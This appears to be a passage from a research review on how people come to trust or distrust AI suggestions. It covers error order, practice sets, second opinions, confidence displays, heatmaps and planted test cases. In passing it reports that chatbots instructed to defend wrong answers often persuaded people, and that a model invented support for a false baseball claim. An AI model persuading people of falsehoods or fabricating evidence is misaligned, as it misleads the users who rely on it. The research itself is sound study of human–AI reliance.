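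The participants' final estimates of the AI's accuracy are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Trained participants who had seen the right names first still gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen the wrong names first. The first group tended to overestimate the AI's accuracy and the second to underestimate it.

Comments from the 27 trained participants who saw the wrong names first suggest that an early impression can last. Although the last 19 names were all correct, eleven participants said they did not trust the system at all, and five said their trust had fallen over time. Eight said their trust had risen slightly.

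Order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the AI too much either way, probably because they couldn't tell which names were wrong. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might react as the trained participants did if they could recognise the errors. If so, order could also affect novices in training where someone marks each suggestion as right or wrong.

Timing may matter less over several days. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) asked 201 people to search for homes that met a list of requirements, in three sessions over a week. Participants could ask an AI for suggestions, which were either all correct or all incorrect within a session. Eight groups covered every possible order of good and bad sessions.

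When only one session was good, average trust over the week was higher if that session came first than if it came last. When two were good, their order made no significant difference. People who had a bad session followed by two good ones trusted the AI more after each good session. These averages have the same weakness as Nourani and colleagues' trust ratings, because a good first session can raise every later rating as well as its own.

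People's behavior in the last session is better evidence of reliance. The table shows what share of the participants who asked for a suggestion followed it in each of the session's two searches.

| First two sessions | Followed a right suggestion in the last session | Followed a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 84% and 89% | 11% and 11% |
| Both bad | 67% and 73% | 13% and 14% |

Two bad sessions seem to have made people reject more correct suggestions without making them better at rejecting wrong ones. Each figure comes from only 7 to 19 people, so the pattern could be due to chance. Participants could check a suggested home against the requirements, which probably explains why so few in either group accepted a wrong one. Among people whose AI was always wrong, the share who requested a suggestion fell from 54% in their first search to 29% in their last.

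The evidence on order among clinicians is also mixed. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that trust declined from case to case in one series of cases but not in another. Clinicians who trusted one recommendation also tended to trust the next, but the researchers could not tell whether the earlier case had caused this. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than correct ones.

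### How long distrust lasts

Nourani and colleagues report that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make an error tended to avoid it and favour a human. This is the best-known evidence that errors put people off algorithms, but it does not concern the order of errors. A trainer also needs to know how many errors it takes to do lasting damage to trust.

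Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The AI's accuracy was usually 70%, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, ranging from 45% to 85% for correct answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones.

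For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, each with at least 70% confidence, then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. These participants went on to bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who had not seen the confident errors.

The bets measured people's confidence in their own judgement, since someone who thought the AI was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. The smaller bets therefore suggest that people felt less able to tell when to believe the AI, not just that they expected it to fail.

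Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Cents earned per question, from question 19 | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 | 5.8 cents | 84% |

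A single confident error did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three or more did. Errors beyond the fifth did not reduce bets further. People who had seen five errors judged the AI's later answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but bet 1.5 cents less. They seem to have relearned how to interpret the AI's confidence but not regained trust in their ability to do it.

People earned 4.2 cents a question after five right answers with low confidence, 4.0 cents after five wrong answers with high confidence, and 5.2 cents after neither, so the confident errors did more harm. The learning equations that Li and Steyvers fitted would also predict a large effect from confident errors, because users who expect a success learn most from a failure. But the game does not show whether errors scattered among successes would do as much lasting damage as errors in a row.

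The useful effects of an error can last even after trust recovers, as in the spacecraft experiment, where the students kept checking. Manzey and colleagues also report that trust fell less after a second failure than after a first. This may be partly because trust was already lower, but it is another reason to let people encounter an error during training.

Clinicians may lose more trust after an AI error than the AI's record justifies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and cites two in which trust fell sharply after errors even though the AI was performing within expected bounds. It is hard to know how often this leads clinicians to reject good advice, because 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust used clinicians' own reports and only six measured calibration.

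Errors do not always reduce people's trust. DHInsights describes a July 2026 study in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors continued to favour the AI's classification even after seeing results that contradicted it. They had to infer that the AI was wrong from how the patients responded, which is much harder than learning from an example marked as an error.

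### Obvious and subtle errors

An obvious error can greatly reduce users' trust while teaching them little. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), cited by Manzey and colleagues, reported that an automated aid's failures on tasks people find easy undermine their trust in it. One of Nourani and colleagues' trained participants noticed that the AI had improved but already distrusted it because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

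Most of the errors in a practice set should be ones that users might accept, because users would catch most obvious errors without training. Suppose a user catches 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones without practice, and that practice halves the number missed. Out of 100 errors of each kind, the user would then catch two or three more obvious errors and 35 more subtle ones.

It is still worth including one obvious error, because someone who first sees the fracture software make a ridiculous mistake during real work may stop using it. A trainer can show such a mistake alongside difficult fractures that the software found, so that users don't assume it will also fail on harder images.

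Subtle errors are worth showing only if users could have spotted them. Even then, users may look at the evidence without taking it in. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 students who followed a false diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right. A trainer could at least find out whether users have taken in the evidence by asking them to say what it shows before they accept or reject a suggestion.

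### False alarms and misses

A false alarm from the fracture software marks a place where the user can look, but a missed fracture leaves the user with no mark to show where to look or that there is anything to find.

Experience may protect people from being misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable. When the AI had raised a false alarm, they gave that rating to only 7 of 30. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, while for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

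An AI's misses can mislead even professional scan readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, apparently because they took the absence of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more errors than the AI would normally make.

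Misses may also reduce trust more than false alarms do. The email assistant that missed meeting requests seemed less accurate to its users than the one that raised false alarms, although both were right half the time. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a study of self-driving cars in which undetected obstacles affected trust more than false alarms did. But trainers can't leave out misses to protect trust, because the 2008 training experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for the other.

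### A worked practice sequence

To combine these findings, a trainer might show users of the fracture software 45 past images. For each one, users say what they see, look at the software's suggestion, decide, and then learn the correct answer.

1. **Introduction.** The trainer says that the software is wrong about once in 20 images, and that the practice will contain many more errors so that users can learn to recognise them.
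2. **Images 1 to 5.** Four suggestions are right, and the third is wrong.
3. **Images 6 to 25.** Ten suggestions are right and ten are wrong, with no more than two wrong in a row. Five of the errors are false alarms and five are misses, and one of the ten is obvious. Six of the wrong suggestions and one of the right ones involve an implant.
4. **Images 26 to 45.** Nineteen suggestions are right and one is wrong. Three images show implants, including the one with the error.
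5. **Reminder.** The trainer repeats the true error rate and tells users to look again whenever they see an implant.

In the middle block, the software is wrong on six of the seven images with implants. In the last block, it is wrong on only one of three such images, so users can see that an implant is a reason to check a suggestion, not to reject it. The reminder matters because 12 of the 45 suggestions are wrong, and a user who went by that count would put the error rate at 27%, more than five times the true figure.

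Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Give the correct answer after each image | Experiments: without feedback, people's trust hardly responded to a chatbot's record |
| Include both false alarms and misses | Experiments, but with very small groups |
| Show an error among the first five images | Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, which did not separate timing from the number of failures |
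| Begin with mostly right suggestions | Nourani and colleagues' experiment, which measured trust but not reliance |
| Avoid long runs of errors | A guess from Dhuliawala and colleagues' results, since they did not test scattered errors |
| State the true error rate | Arithmetic, though people may only partly believe the figure |
| End with 20 images at the normal error rate | Arithmetic, and the roughly 20 successes that trust took to recover in the spacecraft experiment |
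| Make half the middle block wrong | Judgement |
| Include one obvious error | Judgement |

The share of errors in the middle block is the easiest of the weaker choices to test. A hospital could randomly assign half its trainees to a version with five errors in that block instead of ten, then compare how well the two groups tell right suggestions from wrong ones on new images, with the software making errors at its normal rate. If both groups did equally well, the version with fewer errors would be better, because it gives a less distorted picture of the software's accuracy.

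## What to show alongside each suggestion

Even with a good practice set, users still have to judge each new suggestion. Designers can try to help by showing a competing answer, the case against the suggestion, a confidence score or an explanation beside it, or by requiring users to give their own answer first. In experiments, most of these aids changed how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but few made people better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

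### Several answers to one question

The most direct way to show right and wrong suggestions together is to give two or more answers to the same question. If the answers conflict, the user knows immediately that at least one is wrong.

Suppose two AI systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. How much their agreement reveals depends on how many errors they share:

| Share of each system's errors that the other also makes | Questions on which they agree | Right when they agree | First system's errors exposed by disagreement |
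|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated errors) | 68% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

When two systems disagree, the user learns that the question needs a closer look, but not which answer to believe. If the systems make all the same errors, they never disagree, and the second answer only gives false reassurance.

In a small exploratory study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some people said they grew more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Such repetition is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because two answers from the same model are especially likely to share an error.

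In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI contradicts itself. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three AI-written passages of up to 180 words. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others argued for Germany. The table shows how many people switched to the answer most passages supported, among those who saw more than one passage and had first given a different answer.

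| | All passages agreed | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to the right answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right at first, switched to the wrong answer | 15 of 16 (94%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, including people who had to give up a right answer to do so. When one passage contradicted the others, people were about 25 percentage points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small and everyone read about the same question, but the results don't suggest that conflicting passages helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

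People who saw conflicting passages also thought the AI was less capable. They scored about the same as other people on three questions about the text. After adjusting for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right, Lee and colleagues found that conflict improved understanding, but only for people who had two passages to read. Some people with three passages seem to have chosen the answer that appeared most often. For example, one participant was confident in Germany because it had come up twice.

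*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in showing people an AI's two most likely answers. On 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence, seeing both answers raised people's accuracy well above the baseline when the AI was right, but did not help significantly when it was wrong. The study also tested splitting questions into smaller parts, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers, and did not find the same imbalance.

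AIs that make the same mistake can mislead experts too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 82% of the time afterwards. Teams that were right at first switched to a wrong answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs made the same mistake.

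An AI could also mislead a team by making the same error as the team. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

### Second opinions

A second opinion can come from a colleague or from another AI. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's judgement of every review. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews.

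Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups, and accuracy did not change significantly. With the most agreeable peers, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. If those effects held for an AI that is right on a share *a* of cases, accuracy would change by this many points:

12.0 × (1 − *a*) − 6.1 × *a*

The result is positive only if *a* is below about 66%. If the AI is more accurate than that, second opinions of this kind would reduce the number of right answers.

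Estimates from the researchers' statistical model show how a typical participant reacted to the most agreeable peers on a single review:

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No second opinion | 87% | 79% |
| The peer agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| The peer disagreed with the AI | 67% | 55% |

Disagreement made participants much less likely to follow the AI, whether its suggestion was right or wrong. Their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones was low with or without a disagreement (d′ of about 0.3).

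Disagreement can still help such people if it is much more common when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The most agreeable peers disagreed with 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the reviews, a disagreement from one of these peers raised the chance of an AI error from 25% to 43%. The least agreeable peers disagreed with 73% of wrong answers and 69% of right ones, so a disagreement from one of them raised that chance only to 26%. Yet the least agreeable peers reduced reliance on the AI the most. People seem to have responded to how often peers disagreed rather than to how well a disagreement predicted an AI error.

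The label on the second opinion mattered little. In another experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues attributed the same judgements either to a worker or to a second AI, and again found that second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

Showing second opinions only on request might avoid this problem. In a third experiment with 336 people, some could press a button to see a peer's judgement. Most never used it. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance rose significantly and over-reliance did not fall significantly. But 31 people asked at least once for an opinion from the most agreeable peers, and the researchers matched them with similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance.

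That result is promising but weak. People who choose to ask for another opinion may be more careful in ways that age, education and a short reasoning test don't capture. They also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of those reviews) than when it was right (47%).

Second opinions also take time. Participants spent significantly longer on each review when their peers often disagreed with the AI. An organisation would also have to pay for a colleague's time or run a second AI system.

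### Arguments for and against

An AI can also give the user a case for each side and let them decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 used Wikipedia passages to give a verdict on each claim with a short explanation, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. Some participants saw this explanation, some saw arguments from the same model for and against the claim, and some saw the Wikipedia passages.

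The table splits the claims by whether the model's verdict was right. It also gives a d′, calculated from the group averages, which measures how well people's answers agreed with right verdicts and disagreed with wrong ones, including the answers of people who never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
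| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Compared with a single explanation, the two arguments raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where the model's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 where it was right. Because the verdict was right far more often, people would get fewer claims right overall. Discrimination was almost the same, so the second argument seems to have worked much like a general warning. With only 16 people in each group, though, the study could have missed moderate differences.

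One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. The model correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but made up support for third place when arguing for it. A reader who doesn't know baseball has no way to choose between the two arguments. In about 42% of the decisions the researchers analysed, people chose the argument that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments gave the same answer because the model had failed to argue for its assigned side.

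Those failures were a useful clue, but users may see them less often with newer models that can argue well for a false claim. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots instructed to defend wrong answers often persuaded people.

People discriminated better with the Wikipedia passages than with the model's arguments, but they took about 2.5 minutes to check each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with an explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time and did not significantly improve accuracy. Si and colleagues recommend reading the sources when a claim matters.

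### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes only a glance to read. Earlier research, including a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, suggested that such scores can help people calibrate their reliance. They help only if the AI is usually more confident when it is right and users know what the numbers mean. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn what the numbers mean from feedback.

Confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable. One question in the quiz tournaments asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. When teams cited confidence scores as the reason for their choice, they were right only 52% of the time. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all systems' scores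 on one scale.

A chatbot's answer may also contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed scores would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Everyone saw the same answer text, but one group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw darker shading on words where the model's uncertainty was higher. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

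| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or how long they took. Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often for both right and wrong answers, so it raised their trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

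People checked less when they saw a score for each step. They opened a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Some of this may have been sensible, because people who saw these scores searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%). But their accuracy was no higher, and people who stop checking depend on the scores being right. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the displays did not help partly because the model was overconfident, and they deliberately did not select answers with good scores.

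Confidence scores did better in Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, which compared six displays in a meal-planning task for people with diabetes. The study had 108 participants, 18 for each display. Everyone answered 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time after seeing one of these:

- a written explanation
- a picture showing what the AI had focused on
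- the AI's confidence, with an estimate of the user's own
- a request to rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect
- a chart of the AI's past performance and their own

Accuracy rose significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence scores (p = 0.004), but not with the requests for ratings or the reflective questions. The abstract also reports gains from written explanations and the performance chart, while the results section instead reports a gain from the pictures, so the study is a poor guide to those three. Even the gain from confidence scores could be partly due to participants having another chance to think about each question, and the groups were very small.

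### Explanations and heatmaps

An explanation is supposed to let the user check the AI's reasoning. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found people did not make significantly better decisions when they were shown the AI's explanations.

An explanation can make any suggestion more convincing, including a wrong one. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference to over-reliance, while written reasoning appears to have increased it. Experience helped somewhat, as tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers 76% when the AI gave a wrong suggestion and nothing else.

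Explanations that make people rely more on an AI can also make their decisions more accurate if they were rejecting too much good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. The share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% when people saw a single overall suggestion to 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a separate suggestion for each type of data. As in the study's other comparisons, people followed the AI more often but didn't get better at spotting its errors. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one, and they would have done better by always following it.

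Heatmaps, like those in the melanoma study, are meant to let users notice if the AI relied on the wrong part of an image. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested them with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes also report on them. Each participant received three of the 21 examinations at random. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21. Participants judged each image first without AI help and then with a heatmap. Finally, they saw the AI's diagnosis of the whole examination with its confidence as a percentage.

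| Accuracy | Image alone | With heatmap | With diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Fracture or other abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Heatmaps did not help overall, and they significantly reduced accuracy on examinations that contained an abnormality. The drop was largest among students, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 51%. Rainey and colleagues suggest that heatmaps are too coarse to support a diagnosis and may have confused people even when the AI was right.

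The diagnosis and confidence score helped more. By the end, people agreed with the AI's right diagnoses about 13 percentage points more often than at first, and with its wrong ones only 5 points more often. That suggests they could partly tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, though looking at all the images again before seeing the diagnosis may also have helped. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Participants could not always have spotted an error from the confidence score, since one wrong diagnosis had a score of 99.3%.

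Many participants used phones or home computers, which partly explains their low accuracy. Everyone also saw the aids in the same order, so the study cannot show how the diagnosis would have worked if participants had not seen the heatmap first.

People might benefit more from explanations if they knew what to look for. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations in their tournaments. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, but coherent reasoning and a clear understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. Specific evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both which explanations players chose and which answers were right. In one case, an AI agreed with a team's answer at 95% confidence, while the other AI gave a different answer at 80% confidence but based it on the text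 of the question. The team switched to the second AI's answer, which was right.

### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Designers can also hide the suggestion until users have given their own answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a method that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions so that people think harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods in 2021. According to Lu and colleagues' summary of the evidence, cognitive forcing significantly reduces over-reliance but tends to increase under-reliance.

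In Tejeda and colleagues' image-classification experiment, greater independence of this kind lowered accuracy. With a less accurate AI, it could be a benefit.

Users who answer first can compare their answer with the suggestion, but they still may not know which is right. All participants in the meal-planning study answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people who had been right changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When it was right, people who had been wrong changed to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%). Participants were therefore no more willing to change their answers when the suggestion was right than when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the suggestion immediately, so over-reliance might have been even higher if participants hadn't answered first.

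Asking users to answer first also relies on them having an answer they have some confidence in. Quiz teams that had no answer, or little confidence in one, took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. For such users, answering first adds work and gives them little to check the AI's answer against.

If users must give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, those who can answer have to do the whole task without help. A radiologist might accept that for a few difficult scans a day, but someone using an AI to sort hundreds of emails would save no time. An organisation could limit the extra work by requiring a first answer only for the kinds of cases where the AI is known to fail.

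### Combining an aid with examples

Examples and aids could make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the hospital with the fracture software buys a second program that is also wrong about one image in 20. Of the first program's 50 errors in 1,000 images, 30 involve metal implants. If both programs make the same errors on images with implants, they will agree on all 30. The other 20 errors each program makes will rarely be on the same images, so the programs will disagree on about 40 images.

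| Images the user rechecks | Number of images | First program's errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Those on which the programs disagree | About 40 | About 20 |
| Those that show an implant | 125 | 30 |
| Both groups | About 165 | About 50 |

A user who had learned about implants from examples would know to recheck those images even when the programs agreed, while a user who relied on disagreement alone would be falsely reassured. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that knowing where each adviser tends to err would help people decide which one to believe when the two disagree.

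There is little evidence for such combinations, and some of it is discouraging. In the IntegrAI experiments, people who had both lessons and case-by-case recommendations did no better than people who had only lessons. The recommendations came from the same regions as the lessons, so they gave trained users little new information. A second opinion or a confidence score might add more.

The quiz tournaments are more encouraging. Teams saw two AIs' answers side by side and could watch how each AI performed from round to round. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Teams started with no information about the AIs' accuracy, so they may have learned from seeing the AIs succeed and fail. But the topics and each team's chosen AIs also changed between rounds, and there was no comparison group that played without seeing the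 AIs' records. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users a record, updated as they work, of the subjects in which the AI has succeeded and failed.

The performance chart in the meal-planning study was a simple version of such a record, but it showed only overall results. The accuracy gain in the group that saw the chart was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Rainey and colleagues likewise recommend showing new users cases that the AI got wrong, but did not test this.

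None of these studies randomly assigned people to marked examples, a second opinion, both or neither. A trial with those four groups could show whether the combination helps people tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Its test cases would have to include errors that both advisers make, because disagreement cannot expose them.

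## Keeping reliance appropriate during everyday use

Someone who has learned when to rely on an AI may get out of the habit of checking its suggestions in everyday work. Errors are rarer than they were in the practice sessions, so most checks only confirm that the AI was right. Some of what the user learned can also become outdated when the developer replaces the model.

### Why good habits fade

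People tend to miss things they seldom see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

An AI's errors are also rare targets for the user who is supposed to catch them. In the practice sequence for the fracture software, 12 of 45 suggestions were wrong, but the true rate is one in 20. At that rate, a user who reads ten images a day will encounter an error every two days on average. A better version of the software would make errors even rarer.

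Even people who know a system well can stop watching it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Jon McNeill's 2016 test of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

The effects of training can last for some days. Two days after their workshop, the French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study still questioned a chatbot more than other pupils did. In the control-room experiment with a week between training and test, the groups began the test with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared as the participants worked. Neither study shows what people remember after a month.

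Extra alertness can fade quickly. Chen and Howe report that after a burst of frequent targets, people return to their old habits within a few dozen trials. Knowledge of a specific weakness, such as an AI's failure on metal implants, may last longer than a general sense that errors are common, but an employer would have to test users to find out.

### Planting errors in the normal flow of work

A planted test reminds users during ordinary work how the fracture software fails. The hospital takes an old X-ray that the software got wrong and whose correct diagnosis is certain, and puts it in a user's queue with the software's suggestion. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion as usual, and the screen immediately reveals that this was a test and shows the correct diagnosis. The hospital also learns whether the user caught the error.

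Airports have used a similar method for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns immediately whether the software inserted it. If so, the screener examines the X-ray again with the fake item removed.

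Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests. Those whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a chance of about 85% compared with 79%.

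Screeners' results on planted images reflect a real ability to detect threats but overstate it, because screeners detected a higher proportion of planted items than of real ones. A screener who finds 90% of planted weapons will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

The screeners in this study looked for weapons without any AI suggestions. The airport data therefore show how to run planted tests at scale, but not how well such tests would keep people from following wrong AI advice.

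### How many tests it takes to judge one person

Some planted images are much harder than others, so a screener can get a low score by bad luck. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They found that it grows with the number of tests as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

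Here *r* is the reliability of the original set of tests and *k* is how many times longer the new set is. The table shows how many planted images each screener had to see in half a year.

| Reliability | What it is good enough for | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about a person, at minimum | 159 | 324 | 214 |
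| 0.9 | Decisions about a person, ideally | 357 | 728 | 481 |

More planted images were needed to measure each screener's detection rate reliably because the rates had moved closer to the maximum and differed less between screeners. By the last half-year, no screener had seen enough planted images for a reliability of 0.9. Screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year.

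If AI errors vary in difficulty as much as planted weapons do, a hospital that plants one error per user each working day would need about ten months for users' scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and nearly two years to reach 0.9. After one month, or 20 tests, the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation between users' scores would be due to chance.

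Results come much sooner for a whole department than for one person. Twenty users would together face 100 planted errors in a week, enough to tell roughly whether over-reliance is closer to 20% or 40%. Planted tests therefore work better for checking whether training still works than for ranking staff.

### Whether planted tests make people better or just more suspicious

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that detection rates rose in airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. Screeners also said the technique made the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much it helps.

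Becker and colleagues tested the idea on students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 81 students, real targets appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The researchers then added 50 planted displays, 80% with one of the two target letters and 20% with the other. When the real target was the letter planted more often, students found it 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5% without planted displays. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% was not significant.

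Half of the students saw the answer after each planted display. The feedback was not essential, though there was some sign it helped with the letter planted less often. The researchers conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect a particular kind of target and look for its features. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which practice with missed alarms did not help students reject false diagnoses. A hospital that plants only false alarms may do little to help users notice missed fractures.

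The students' false alarms stayed below 2%, so they were not simply reporting more targets. But one display in six was planted, a far higher proportion than any airport uses, and letters are easier to recognise than fractures.

In harder tasks, planted cases sometimes only make people more willing to report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe report that two later studies, one of cytologists and one of baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved d′, the measure of discrimination.

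Chen and Howe tested two ways of searching images for fuzzy discs that imitated tumours. In one, two people read each image. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The planted targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, and d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. However, they compared planted targets with double reading, so planted targets could still help someone who would otherwise read alone without them. The experiment also used small groups of laboratory volunteers rather than radiologists.

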